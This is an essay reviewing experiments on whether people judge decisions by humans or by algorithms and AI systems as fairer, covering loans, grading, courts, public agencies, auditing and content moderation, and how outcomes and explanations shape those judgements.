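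Before the first error, ratings of the analyst and the model did not differ significantly. After it, both ratings fell, but the model's fell further. When the first error came from a biased assessor, the gap was 0.71 standard deviations for accuracy and 0.43 for fairness. After an unbiased error, the gap was not significant. However, these tests did not compare the two gaps with each other, and the largest gap after an unbiased error (0.35) was not far below the smallest after a biased one (0.43). The results therefore suggest, but do not establish, that people judge a biased machine more harshly than a biased person.

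Their comments mostly followed the same pattern. The researchers could classify comments from 44 people about the analyst and from 34 about the model. Eleven of the 44 said something positive, compared with two of the 34. Two participants praised the fairness of an analyst who had wrongly marked down four women. But people who had seen the analyst complained about poor performance more often (32 percent) than those who had seen the model (24 percent), possibly because those who had seen the model complained instead that they could not understand it.

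This is good evidence that the name of the judge can change how fair an identical result seems. It is weaker evidence on whether the judge matters more than the calculation, because "statistical model" also implies something about how the result was calculated. The experiment kept the results the same but didn't explain how the judge had reached them, so participants may have pictured a formula when they read "statistical model" and a person weighing up the applicant's circumstances when they read "credit analyst".

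Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge (2021), in *Understanding, Explaining, and Utilizing Medical Artificial Intelligence*, found that people believed they understood a doctor's decisions better than an algorithm's, and this made them less willing to use the algorithm. Much of their confidence about the doctor was misplaced, and it fell when they had to explain how a doctor would reach the decision. A brief explanation of the algorithm made people more willing to use it. If the same thing happens with loans, people's preference for a human analyst may rest partly on a mistaken belief that they know how the analyst calculates.

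Similar penalties exist outside lending. RAND's *Assessing and Suing an Algorithm* reports that people judged algorithms more harshly than humans for otherwise identical decisions about employment and unemployment. They saw the algorithms as less fair, more prone to error and less transparent, but not consistently more or less biased.

### More explanation, and a machine that seemed fairer

If people fill gaps in their knowledge with assumptions about the judge, explaining the calculation should make them trust a machine more. Schoeffer, Kuehl and Machowski (2022) tested the effect of explanation in *There Is Not Enough Information*. They trained a random forest on 70 percent of a public dataset of 480 home loan decisions. From the remaining 30 percent, they showed 397 people applications that the model had refused, with one of four amounts of information, each including everything in the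 one before it. Participants answered on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Information given | Informational fairness | Trustworthiness |
|---|---|---|
| Only that the company refused the loan | 2.71 | 3.01 |
| Also that the decision was automated, and the factors used | 2.93 | 3.10 |
| Also the order of importance of the factors | 3.30 | 3.43 |
| Also three counterfactuals | 3.68 | 3.51 |

Listing the factors alone made no significant difference. The order of importance and the counterfactuals each raised informational fairness further, but trustworthiness rose only half as much overall. Explanations also gave people something to object to. For example, one participant who saw the fullest explanation called the model's use of gender unfair and wanted to know how much it had counted. In the researchers' statistical model, more information raised trust by making people feel better informed, but apart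 from that it slightly lowered trust. In the group with the fullest explanation, 22 percent still asked for more information.

In *Perceptions of Fairness and Trustworthiness Based on Explanations*, a second paper from 2022, Schoeffer, Machowski and Kuehl gave 196 people the fullest explanation and changed only its source. Half read that an automated system had refused the loan and explained why, and half read that a company representative had. The automated lender was rated higher for informational fairness (3.68 against 3.47, p = 0.017), although the researchers had expected people to favour the human. Ratings of trustworthiness did not differ significantly.

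Comments suggest that some people expected a machine to be objective. "Automated system is fair by design," one wrote. Participants who knew more about AI rated the automated lender as fairer and more trustworthy, while those who knew less showed no significant preference. As with the biased errors, the researchers tested each group separately, so the role of AI knowledge is less certain than these results suggest.

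The gap of 0.21 points is about a third of a standard deviation, nearly the same size as the fairness gap that Mok and colleagues found in the opposite direction. Several differences could account for the reversal. Schoeffer and colleagues asked whether the lender had given adequate information, while Mok and colleagues asked whether predictions were fair. Schoeffer and colleagues' participants also never saw the lender make a mistake, and in Mok and colleagues' experiment the model fell behind only after the first error. Schoeffer and colleagues' participants were also younger, with an average age of 26, compared with the early forties in the other study.

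The explanation may have removed the human's advantage. People who could read the factors, their order and the counterfactuals did not have to imagine how the lender had decided. They may also have found a precise account more believable from a machine than from an employee. To test this, researchers would have to compare human and automated lenders both with and without an explanation, which neither paper did.

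Together, the two papers allow a rough comparison between the effect of who judges an application and the effect of explaining the calculation. For an automated lender, giving the full explanation instead of a bare list of factors raised informational fairness by 0.75 points, more than three times the 0.21-point difference between the human and automated lenders. These figures come from different experiments, and asking people whether they received adequate information naturally favours fuller explanations. In the 2023 loan study, informational fairness was also the weaker predictor of whether people thought the process was fair overall.

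## Worker qualifications and student grades: the pull of the outcome

The loan and rental experiments used a stranger's case so readers had nothing to gain or lose. But people who receive a decision probably notice first whether it went their way. Tyler's Chicago survey could not show whether a good result makes the process seem fairer. To find out, researchers have to assign good and bad results at random.

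### Passing or failing by chance

Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020), in *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, studied 579 American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. The site uses statistical models to award a "Masters" qualification, which gives workers access to exclusive and often better-paid tasks. In early 2019 the researchers told workers that the site was trying out a new algorithm for awarding it. The workers read about how the algorithm was built and how often it made mistakes, and had to pass a quiz on this to continue. They then predicted their own result, entered their worker ID and learned whether they had passed. The results were random, as the researchers explained at the end.

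Failing lowered the workers' ratings of the algorithm's fairness by 1.03 points on a seven-point scale (95 percent range 0.82 to 1.25). Wang and colleagues also showed half the workers error rates of about 6.4 percent for every group, and the other half unequal rates, such as 10.7 percent for women and 2.6 percent for men. The unequal rates lowered these ratings by 0.40 points (95 percent range 0.18 to 0.61), and the two ranges do not overlap. In their regressions, a worker's own result explained about 12 percent of the variation in fairness ratings, and unequal errors explained about 2 percent.

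However, the researchers tried only one set of unequal error rates and did not say whether the errors helped or harmed the groups with higher rates. A bias that clearly harmed women might have lowered the ratings further.

Workers who failed may have had reasons other than self-interest for rating the process as less fair. Of the 579 workers, 426 expected to pass, and people who think they deserve to pass have some reason to consider an algorithm inaccurate if it fails them. One of the six fairness questions asked whether the process would make mistakes. But failing also lowered the ratings of workers who had expected to fail. Some of them may have expected the process to be unfair. One woman over 54 wrote that her age and sex put her at a disadvantage, and a fail would have confirmed her suspicion.

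### Who checked the result, and how the algorithm worked

Wang and colleagues also varied how the organisation had developed and used the algorithm.

| What varied | Change in perceived fairness (points) |
|---|---|
| Fail rather than pass | −1.04 |
| Unequal rather than equal error rates | −0.40 |
| Staff then consider each case, rather than the algorithm deciding alone | +0.09 |
| Machine learning rather than rules written by experts | +0.14 |
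| Published rather than secret details | −0.15 |
| Built by in-house computer scientists rather than an outside company | +0.13 |
| Built by in-house computer scientists and other staff rather than an outside company | +0.20 |

None of the last five effects was significant, and together they explained less than 1 percent of the variation. This is one of the few experiments to vary both the judge and the calculation and measure their effects on the same scale, and it found no clear effect of either. Allowing for uncertainty, human review might have raised fairness ratings by up to about 0.3 points and machine learning by up to about 0.4, both well under half the size of the effect of failing.

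One sentence about each feature may have been too little to make workers care. The message with the result said that the algorithm had processed the worker's history but didn't mention that a member of staff had reviewed the case, so workers may have assumed that nobody had done so yet. This weakens the experiment as evidence against the idea that people value knowing a person has examined their case.

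The penalty for unequal errors was about one point larger if an outside company had built the algorithm than if in-house computer scientists had. Wang and colleagues suggest that people assume colleagues have a good reason for the errors but doubt that an outside company has workers' interests in mind. Having workers' interests in mind is close to what Mayer and colleagues call benevolence. Publishing details of the algorithm also increased the penalty by about half a point, although this result is less secure because the researchers tested ten such combinations.

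### A grade lower than expected

*How Much Information?* (Kizilcec, 2016) describes a university class in which each teaching assistant graded a different group of students, and some graded more harshly than others. Students with harsh graders complained. They calmed down when the instructor promised to correct the grades statistically, but became upset again when they saw the original and corrected grades side by side.

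Kizilcec tested this pattern with 103 learners in an online course. Several classmates graded each learner's essay, and an algorithm adjusted the grades for each classmate's bias and accuracy. Learners also graded their own essays. Kizilcec counted a grade as lower than expected if it was more than two points below the grade the learner gave. Each learner saw one of three messages and then rated their trust in the grading from 0 to 6.

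| Message | Trust when the grade was lower than expected | Trust when it was not |
|---|---|---|
| This is the grade you received from your peers | 3.02 | 4.18 |
| Also: a statistical procedure corrects for harsh, easy and inaccurate graders | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| Also: the individual grades, and how the procedure adjusted them | 2.77 | 3.89 |

The shortest message mentioned only the judges, the next added the calculation, and the longest also showed the individual grades. Among disappointed learners, trust was 0.70 points higher with the middle message than with the shortest, but it was lowest with the longest. Kizilcec suggests that the extra detail either confused people or drew their attention back to the disappointing grade. Learners did report understanding the system less well with the longest message than with the middle one.

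The evidence for this rise and fall is thin. The gap in trust between disappointed and satisfied learners varied significantly with the message (p = 0.035), but Kizilcec did not report a direct test of whether the middle message raised trust among the disappointed. The gap closed partly because satisfied learners who saw that message trusted the system less than those who saw the shortest one (3.70 against 4.18). The middle message also described the procedure as correcting for unfair graders, which is more than a neutral description. Finally, learners were not randomly assigned to be disappointed, and people who overrate their own essays may differ from others in how they react to explanations.

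Kizilcec could not study pleasant surprises because too few learners received a better grade than they expected. Sun, Liao and colleagues (2026) studied them with a fake dating site in *Does transparency matter when an AI system meets performance expectations?* They told 227 single Americans that the site's algorithm normally found five "Top Picks" for each user, then showed them two, five or ten. Participants could get a detailed explanation of the algorithm, a brief one or none. Detailed explanations increased trust when the site found more or fewer matches than promised, while brief ones worked better when it found exactly five.

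The university's announcement, Penn State's *To explain or not?*, differs on some of this. It reports that people who got five matches trusted the site without an explanation, and that a simple explanation was enough for those who got ten. In both accounts, people who got only two needed the most detail. With nine groups of about 25 people, the finer distinctions are uncertain. Still, both accounts suggest that people want reasons when a result surprises them, even if the surprise looks like good news. Sundar, one of the researchers, suggests that users who got ten matches might wonder whether their criteria were too broad.

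### Good and bad news from a human or an AI

Unlike these experiments, *For Me or Against Me?* (Choi and Chao, 2024) compared a human judge with an AI judge, in six experiments with 2,794 people. In the second, 421 Americans imagined a dispute with a coworker over credit for a project and a bonus. Either a human resources manager with ten years' experience or an AI system trained on ten years of personnel data settled the dispute. Participants then rated on a seven-point scale how fair, unbiased and impartial the decision-maker was.

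Losing the dispute lowered these ratings by 2.35 points when the manager decided and by 1.51 when the AI did. The choice of judge made much less difference. People who lost rated the AI 0.53 points higher than the manager, while people who won rated it 0.31 points lower, a difference that was not significant. An earlier experiment with 177 students in Asia produced the same pattern.

Wang and colleagues' figures show a similar pattern. Human review had a small average effect on fairness ratings, which rose among workers who passed and fell among those who failed, although the difference between these effects narrowly missed significance. The table shows how many points fairer people rated the process with human review than without it.

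| Comparison | After a good result | After a bad result |
|---|---|---|
| Online workers: staff review or algorithm alone (equal error rates) | +0.22 | −0.20 |
| Students: manager or AI | +0.23 | −0.72 |
| American adults: manager or AI | +0.31 | −0.53 |

Only the two larger differences after a bad result are significant on their own. Choi and Chao argue that people who get good news have no reason to examine the judge, while people who get bad news look for signs of bias and find a human easier to suspect. In another of their experiments, students practised clicking on dots, and then either an "AI" or a research assistant told them they had to do five more rounds. They thought the AI was fairer, apparently because it seemed unemotional rather than because it seemed objective.

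If AI's advantage comes from suspicion of bias, telling people that AI can be biased should reduce it. Choi and Chao tested this with 1,092 people, all of whom imagined being refused a bonus, and concluded that a reminder of AI bias removed the advantage. But their published figures compare each group with the average of all three groups, not with the manager. Those figures imply that the AI scored about 0.29 points higher than the manager without the reminder and about 0.16 higher with it. The reminder may have roughly halved the gap, but neither the reduction nor the remaining gap is clearly distinguishable from chance.

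Ten earlier studies, reported in *Thumbs Up or Down* (Yalcin, Lim and colleagues, 2022), found something different. The researchers told people that a human or an algorithm had accepted or rejected their application, for example for a loan or a membership. Accepted applicants thought better of the company if a human had decided, while for rejected applicants the judge made little difference. Managers had predicted the reverse. Yalcin and colleagues think people find it easier to take credit for success when a person has recognised their merits, but can blame any judge for a rejection. Their summary in MIT Sloan Management Review, *How Do Customers React When Their Requests Are Evaluated by Algorithms?*, adds that telling accepted customers a human monitored the algorithm did little to improve their opinion of the company. This is consistent with the loan study, where human supervision did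 not raise perceived fairness.

Choi and Chao explain the difference by saying that Yalcin and colleagues' applicants hoped to gain something new, while their own participants were employees who could lose standing they already had. This isn't entirely convincing, because a bonus that an employee has never received is as much a gain as a loan is. The questions also differed. Yalcin and colleagues asked what people thought of the company, while two of Choi and Chao's three questions were about bias and impartiality, where people often expect machines to do well. In both sets of experiments, though, a human compared better with a machine after good news than after bad.

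### A teacher the pupils know

People do not always prefer an algorithm's judgement when the result is bad. In *Teacher or Artificial Intelligence?*, Zhang, Fan and Qi (2026) asked 250 seventh-grade pupils in Henan, China, to imagine that either their regular teacher or an AI system had given them 6 out of 10 for a set of mathematics exercises. Pupils accepted the teacher's grade more readily than the AI's (4.48 against 3.47 on a seven-point scale) and thought it fairer. Some pupils also read that they had lost four points for skipping steps and leaving out key derivations. This explanation raised acceptance by 0.90 points, almost as much as having a teacher do the grading.

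The explanation raised perceived fairness by 0.82 points on a five-point scale for the teacher but only 0.25 for the AI, so the gap between them grew from 0.31 to 0.88. Zhang and colleagues had expected explanations to make the AI seem more like the teacher. But explanations don't always widen the gap. In *Rejected by an AI?* (2025), Malin, Fleiß and colleagues gave 921 people scenarios in which they were turned down for a job. An explanation made the process seem fairer whether an AI or a human had rejected them.

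A serious weakness of the school study is that the researchers assigned one whole class to each of the four versions but analysed the pupils as if they had assigned them individually. If the class that read about an explanation from the teacher liked its teacher more than the other classes did, that alone could have widened the gap. The difference between teacher and AI is a little more reliable because it is based on two classes on each side, but that is still very few.

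Zhang and colleagues suggest that the pupils' attachment to their teachers and inexperience with AI grading outweighed any belief that machines are more objective. This is plausible. Bad news may make people look harder at whoever judged them, but their conclusions depend on what they already know. They may suspect a stranger, such as the manager in Choi and Chao's experiments, of favouritism, while a pupil may have years of reasons to trust a teacher.

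The outcome therefore matters more than who the judge is most clearly when people have something at stake and know the judge only from a short description. Bystanders have no such stake, but they may still agree or disagree with a result, such as a social media platform's removal of someone else's post. The outcome changes the judge's effect when it gives people a reason to ask whether the judge was biased, or a chance to take credit for being chosen.

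Since every pupil got 6 out of 10, the school study cannot show whether a better grade would have changed the teacher's advantage. Zhang and colleagues expect a high grade to shrink the gap, because happy pupils would care less about who had graded them. Yalcin and colleagues' results suggest that the gap would grow, because praise from a teacher is easier to take personally. Giving half the pupils 9 out of 10, and assigning pupils individually rather than by class, would test both predictions.

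## Courts and public agencies: human and automated decision-makers

Few people know the judge who will sentence them or the official who will handle their application as well as a pupil knows a teacher, so most can base their trust only on the office and its procedure.

### A gap between human and AI judges

In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) asked 1,710 Americans in September 2020 to read about John Smith, a 25-year-old who loses his case. In one version, an arbitrator refuses him a refund for a $2,500 camera that he says arrived with a smudged lens. In another, he is denied bail after police find four pounds of marijuana in his car. In the third, he gets the maximum sentence for manslaughter because a bank teller had a fatal heart attack when he waved a gun at her.

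The decision-maker was either a human or an algorithm, and the text described both as highly accurate. John either had a hearing or did not. If he appeared before the algorithm, he spoke to a computer that transcribed his words so that the algorithm could assess his credibility and emotions. The reasoning was either easy to follow, like a flowchart that anyone could check, or too complex to describe in simple terms. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that the procedure was fair. In March 2021 the researchers repeated the experiment with 5,086 people, using only the bail case.

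| Feature | Change in fairness, first experiment | Change in fairness, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm rather than human | −0.47 | −0.58 |
| Hearing rather than none | +0.30 | +0.29 |
| Reasoning easy to follow rather than not | +0.31 | +0.30 |

In the second experiment, a hearing and reasoning that people could follow each made up for about half of the human-AI fairness gap. An algorithm with both scored about as high as a human with neither, which Chen and colleagues call "algorithmic offsetting". But human judges can also hold hearings and explain their decisions, and both features helped the human at least as much. A hearing raised ratings by 0.36 points for the human and 0.23 for the algorithm, a difference that was not significant. If a court gave everyone a hearing and a clear decision, the gap would probably remain. Offsetting works only if an AI judge can offer things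 that human courts do not. That is possible, since many human proceedings have no hearing and an AI might provide one more cheaply.

These experiments also measured the effects of the judge and of understandable reasoning on the same scale. In the second experiment, the judge's effect was nearly twice as large, and the difference of 0.28 points is about four standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. In the first, the difference was too small to be sure of. However, participants never saw the flowchart and only read that the reasoning was easy to follow, which is a weaker experience than following it. The judge and the clarity of the reasoning together explained only about 3 percent of the variation in ratings in the second experiment.

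Chen and colleagues also asked why the algorithm seemed less fair. In a mediation analysis, participants' beliefs about accuracy accounted for 29 percent of the gap, and beliefs about whether the judge had considered all the facts accounted for 27 percent. Beliefs about whether the judge understood John's perspective accounted for 12 percent, and beliefs about whether John felt he had a chance to speak for only 2 percent. Chen and colleagues conclude that the human advantage comes mostly from beliefs about the quality of the decision, which could change as machines improve. That reading is optimistic, because participants had already read that the algorithm was highly accurate and still doubted it. People who dislike the idea of a robot judge may also rate it as less accurate for that reason.

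### How much the human has to do

Most real systems put a human somewhere in the process. Two experiments at the Max Planck Institute for Research on Collective Goods in Germany tested ways of making automated public decisions seem fairer. In the earlier one, Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2022), in *Fair Governance with Humans and Machines*, gave 1,598 American online workers one of four procedures:

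- a human assesses the case and decides;
- an algorithm assesses the case, and a human always makes a separate assessment before deciding (high involvement);
- an algorithm assesses the case, and the human has the final say but only sometimes makes a separate assessment (low involvement);
- an algorithm decides, and no official can override it.

Each participant read about the same procedure in three settings. Police chose an area where they would search everyone for weapons, a board admitted pupils to a school, and an immigration officer matched refugees with places where they were likely to find work. Participants did not learn the result of any case, so outcome favourability could not affect their answers. The table gives average fairness ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

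| Setting | Human alone | High involvement | Low involvement | Algorithm alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policing | 4.51 | 5.02 | 4.74 | 4.50 |
| School admissions | 5.15 | 5.29 | 4.86 | 4.70 |
| Refugee placement | 5.00 | 5.29 | 4.94 | 4.71 |
| All three | 4.89 | 5.20 | 4.84 | 4.64 |

Participants rated the combination with high involvement above a human alone, largely because they expected it to be more accurate. This supports the suspicion that the civil servant in the Amsterdam experiment helped partly by adding a second check. Perceived accuracy did not explain the low rating of the algorithm alone, since participants thought it about as accurate as the human. That conflicts with the mediation analysis of the John Smith cases. One possible reason for the conflict is that John always lost, and people who read about a harsh result may express their unease by calling the judge inaccurate.

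More troublingly, participants rated the low-involvement procedure about as fair as one run entirely by humans, even though they had read that its decision "will usually be based on the computer algorithm alone". If people wanted a human because a human considers individual circumstances, an official who seldom looks at the case should not have reassured them. The result fits the accountability explanation better, because this official could still override the algorithm, unlike the official in the fully automated version.

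The two research teams then jointly ran two experiments on sentencing, bail and arbitration with 7,651 participants (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026, *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*). The judge was a human, an algorithm, or a human who consulted the algorithm's recommendation but made the final decision. According to a seminar announcement in the Dutch law journal NJB, *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap*, the human's review was either thorough or brief. Adding the human eliminated the fairness gap even when the review was brief.

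This happened fully among White and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals. The researchers warn of "human-washing", in which nominal oversight makes a flawed algorithm look legitimate. If people respond to a brief review as well as they do to a careful one, a court gains no public trust by paying for the careful one. European data protection law limits fully automated decisions. Critics of such rules doubt that a human reviewer improves the decisions, though in this study the reviewer made them look fairer.

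### Reasons for a refusal

The second Max Planck study, *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap* (Henning and Langenbach, 2024), left the human out of the automated version and changed what the letter said. The 4,250 participants were recruited to match the German population in age, gender and education. Each read about an asylum seeker who wanted to move closer to his sister, a mother applying for a bilingual daycare place and a student applying for a master's programme. The official letter either carried a human signature or stated that the decision was fully automated.

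The letter stated the decision and then gave one of four kinds of reason or none. In the daycare case, for example, it told the mother that the city had no place for her child.

| Kind of reason | What the daycare letter added | Gain, human | Gain, automated | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | – | – | 0.58 |
| Empty | Allocation follows "the applicable regulations" | +0.39 | +0.30 | 0.68 |
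| General rule | Allocation depends on capacity at the chosen centres | +0.34 | +0.48 | 0.44 |
| Counterfactual | The general rule, and that centres further away might have had a place | +0.74 | +1.10 | 0.21 |
| Causal | The general rule, and that the chosen centres had no place free | +0.82 | +1.22 | 0.19 |

Each gain is the difference, in points on a seven-point scale, between a letter's score and that of a letter that gave no reason, averaged over all three cases. The fairness score combined how fair people found the decision with how appropriately they thought the office had treated the applicant.

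Even the empty reason, which gave the applicant no information, helped. It helped the human slightly more than the machine, so it did not narrow the gap. The general rule narrowed the gap a little, but only reasons about the applicant's own case narrowed it a lot, from 0.58 to about 0.2 points. A small gap remained in the combined data and was clearest for daycare. It almost disappeared for university admissions (0.06 points with a causal reason and 0.08 with a counterfactual one), while for refugees it was about 0.2 points and no longer significant.

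Causal and counterfactual reasons did about equally well overall, but people clearly preferred causal reasons for daycare decisions. It is probably easier to accept that there was no room than that you should have applied to centres further from home. Henning and Langenbach point out that counterfactual reasons are often easier to produce for complex models, whose inner workings may be too opaque for a causal explanation. An agency that uses such a model may therefore have to give the kind of reason that some applicants like less.

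In this study, the reasons given affected perceived fairness more than whether a human or a machine decided. A causal reason made an automated decision seem 1.22 points fairer, about twice the gap between human and automated decisions without reasons. An automated letter with a causal reason scored about 0.2 points higher than a signed letter that referred only to the regulations. The causal letters may have worked so well because they came closer to justifying the decision than the explanations in the Amsterdam experiment did.

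The study used the same calculation in every letter and compared amounts and kinds of information about it, so it cannot show whether people would have preferred another way of allocating places. Specific reasons may have helped the machine more than the human decision-maker because they showed that the system had considered the particular applicant. People probably assume this when a person has signed the letter.

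### Honesty towards a human and a machine

All these studies asked people for opinions, whereas Protte and Mir Djawadi (2025), in *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors*, measured what people did when they could gain by lying. In December 2023, 170 students at Paderborn University in Germany each drew a card from an urn in private and reported its number, from 1 to 6. One student per session won 15 euros times the reported number, up to 90 euros. Unknown to the students, 95 of the 100 cards showed a 2, so the researchers could identify liars almost perfectly.

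The chance that an auditor checked the winner's report was the reported number divided by ten. If the report was false, the chance of punishment was the size of the exaggeration divided by the reported number. Together, these rules meant that each point of exaggeration added 10 percentage points to the risk of punishment. A student who drew a 2 and reported a 6 therefore had a 40 percent chance of receiving 15 euros instead of 90. On average, that lie paid 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 15 = 60 euros, compared with 30 for the truth.

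The auditor was either the experimenter, drawing numbered balls, or a computer program. The rules above applied in every case, but only some students knew them. The others knew only that the auditor would decide whether to check and whether to cut the payment.

| Auditor | Rules | Lied | Reported a 6 when lying was the only way to get it | Average exaggeration among liars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Known | 48% | 13% | 2.26 |
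| Machine | Known | 49% | 10% | 2.40 |
| Human | Secret | 40% | 21% | 3.06 |
| Machine | Secret | 58% | 47% | 3.73 |

When students knew the rules, it made almost no difference whether a person or a machine applied them, but when the rules were secret, students told bigger lies to the machine than to a person. The share of students who lied at all did not differ significantly between the four groups.

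The average exaggeration is a weak basis for comparing the groups because each had only 17 to 23 liars, and different kinds of people may have chosen to lie in each. The share of all students who reported a 6 avoids that problem. By a rough calculation, the machine's disadvantage on this measure was about 2.4 standard errors larger under secret rules than under known rules. The result still needs repeating because each secret-rules group had only two sessions.

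In every group, most students thought that humans made more errors and had more discretion than machines, so if they had only been estimating their chances of being caught, they would have had more reason to lie to a human. Protte and Mir Djawadi suggest that people worry more about how they look to a human who catches them. That would not explain why the difference disappeared when the rules were known. Perhaps known rules turned the choice into a gamble with fixed odds, in which the auditor's opinion no longer seemed to matter. This would fit the idea that people pay attention to the judge when they cannot assess the calculation, although lying to an auditor is different from finding it unfair.

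By contrast, participants in a survey experiment by Grolleau, Mungan and Mzoughi (2025), in *Perceptions of Justice*, generally expected punishments from an AI to deter people more than the same punishments from a human judge. When the researchers analysed the two offences separately, the difference was significant for failing to pick up after a dog but not for lighting fires in dry areas. People may expect machines to be strict and still feel less ashamed to cheat them.

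### Has the gap shrunk?

In the four experiments that used a seven-point fairness scale, the gap between ratings of human and automated decision-makers was 0.47 in 2020, 0.58 in 2021, 0.25 in the first Max Planck study and 0.42 in the second, averaged over all the kinds of reason. These gaps do not form a trend, because the studies differed in country, cases and wording. When the German letters gave no reasons, the gap was 0.58, the same as in the American bail experiment.

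The 2026 experiments by Chen and colleagues used the same three kinds of case as the 2022 study and again found that people thought machine judges less fair than human ones. So the gap seems to have persisted after chatbots became widely used, although some of the evidence is older than its publication date suggests. The German letter study, for example, appeared in a journal in 2026, but its data were complete by May 2024. To measure a change over time, researchers would have to give the original John Smith cases to a new, comparable sample of Americans.

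Other recent work also suggests that people are more reluctant to accept AI judges than AI assistants. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of public attitudes, describes a 2024 American study in which people generally preferred human judges, although members of racial and ethnic minorities approved of AI judges more than the majority did. *Kenya Survey*, a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, describes a nationally representative survey about chatbots that work as law clerks, whose research may inform a decision but does not settle it. People saw an AI clerk's influence on legal outcomes as no less legitimate than a human clerk's. This fits the other studies, in which leaving the final decision to a human removed most or all of the gap.

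### Why the answer changes with the stakes and the task

In *Humans versus machines*, the largest comparison across settings, Kern, Gerdon and colleagues (2022) surveyed members of a German panel recruited by random sampling. Such a panel represents the population better than the online workers in most of these experiments. In July 2021, 3,930 people each rated the fairness of four decisions, one from a bank, one about a job, one about early release from prison and one from an employment agency.

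The descriptions varied in three other ways. The decision either helped someone, for example by hiring them, or hurt them, for example by dismissing them. The computer program used data closely related to the decision, either alone or with information about the person from the internet. The program decided alone, recommended a decision to a human, or only supplied information to a human who did the comparing and deciding. There were 42 versions in total, twelve for each setting except prison, which had six because the researchers thought a punitive version too problematic to show people.

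People rated decisions by the program alone as least fair. They rated a recommendation followed by a human decision about as fair as a mainly human decision, and slightly fairer in banking. Adding internet data lowered ratings, but on average by much less than removing the human did in decisions about jobs and prison. So who made the decision again seemed to matter more than what data was used, at least in those two settings. Every version involved a computer, so the results don't show how automation compares with a human working unaided.

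Objections to full automation were strongest for hiring and release from prison, where ratings were already lowest. Kern and colleagues suggest that people are warier of machines when the stakes are high, but they did not measure how high people thought the stakes were, and being refused credit or losing unemployment support can also be devastating. Their other explanation is that people see banking and unemployment decisions as easier to standardise than hiring or release from prison. This resembles Nagtegaal's finding that people prefer humans for complex tasks.

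Evidence from the other studies about the effect of stakes is inconsistent. In the John Smith cases, the gap was 0.35 points for the camera, 0.41 for bail and 0.56 for the prison sentence. The gap rose with the stakes, but the differences were not significant, and the results are compatible with either no increase or an increase of more than half a point. By contrast, a 2020 study by Theo Araujo and colleagues, cited by Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, found that people rated automated decisions as fairer than human ones when the consequences were severe.

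How much people prefer a human decision-maker to an algorithm may depend more on which human they have in mind than on the stakes. In the first Max Planck study, average ratings of the algorithm ranged only from 4.50 for policing to 4.71 for refugee placement, while ratings of the human ranged from 4.51 for a police officer to 5.15 for a school admissions board. The gap vanished for policing because people rated the officer lower than the other human decision-makers. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach think this may reflect a loss of trust in the police after cases of brutality such as the murder of George Floyd in 2020, though they did not test that. The school admissions board was also the only human decision-maker that was a group.

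Two other studies they cite fit this explanation. In one, Black participants preferred red-light cameras to a police officer after seeing a picture that suggested Black citizens were underrepresented in the local force. In the other, students thought an algorithm would make fairer and less biased university admissions decisions than a committee. In both cases, people had reason to suspect the human alternative of bias, as did the employees who had lost a dispute in Choi and Chao's experiments.

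## Social media moderation: visible moderators and perceived accountability

When a social media platform removes a post, most of the people who notice are bystanders. They may feel strongly that it should have stayed up, but they seldom know whether a contractor, a program, a panel of outside experts or a group of other users made the decision.

Moderation is a useful setting for studying perceived accountability, which combines three things users may want: to know who made a decision, to be able to get it changed, and to have someone to blame. A platform can offer any one of these alone. Users who read that an automated system removed their post know who decided, but may have no way to get the post restored. An anonymous appeals team could restore it without anyone learning who made the mistake.

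### Four moderators and nine divisive posts

Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, tested how much the moderator matters to bystanders. They collected 58 real Facebook posts on subjects such as vaccination, racism and electoral fraud, and kept nine that a separate group of users disagreed about. They showed 93 American Facebook users four decisions each. Each decision either removed a post or left it up, and came from one of four moderators: a paid contractor, an algorithm, a panel of experts or a "digital jury" of ordinary users. The researchers picked the post and the decision at random.

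After each decision, participants rated their agreement with five statements from 1 to 5. These covered whether they were satisfied with how the moderator had handled the case, whether the moderator was trustworthy, whether it could be fair and impartial, whether Facebook should keep using it, and whether it should have the authority to decide. The total, from 5 to 25, measures perceived legitimacy, or people's acceptance of an authority. At the end, participants also compared the four moderators directly.

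| Moderator | Legitimacy compared with the average of the four (points) | Chosen as most trustworthy | Chosen as most impartial | Chosen as least impartial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel | +1.14 | 41% | 28% | 8% |
| Contractor | +0.09 | 14% | 9% | 46% |
| Jury of users | −0.55 | 28% | 18% | 36% |
| Algorithm | −0.68 | 30% | 51% | 13% |

The expert panel scored 1.81 points higher than the algorithm and 1.68 higher than the jury. No other difference was significant. Pan and colleagues had expected juries to score higher than experts because juries are more democratic, but 30 percent of participants worried that jurors would impose their own views.

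Agreeing with the decision had a much larger effect on perceived legitimacy than the choice of moderator. Each step on a five-point agreement scale went with 1.87 more points of legitimacy, about the same as the gain from replacing the algorithm with the expert panel. The difference between the two ends of the scale was about 7.4 points. Agreement alone explained about 27 percent of the variation in legitimacy ratings. Because the decisions were random, chance largely determined whether participants got one they agreed with, so agreement probably raised legitimacy rather than the other way round.

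The study probably exaggerates the contrast. Pan and colleagues chose posts that people disagreed about, which widened the range of agreement, and they described each moderator only briefly. One of the five statements, about satisfaction with the handling of the case, also comes close to measuring agreement with the result. That overlap cannot fully explain the contrast, because the pattern was similar when the researchers analysed each statement separately.

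Agreement helped all four moderators by about the same amount. By contrast, in experiments by Choi and Chao and by Yalcin and colleagues, where participants imagined being judged themselves, the result changed how a human compared with a machine. The findings may differ because Pan and colleagues' participants were bystanders, who have no reason to suspect bias against themselves and no success to take credit for. But with only 93 participants, Pan and colleagues could easily have missed a modest difference between moderators.

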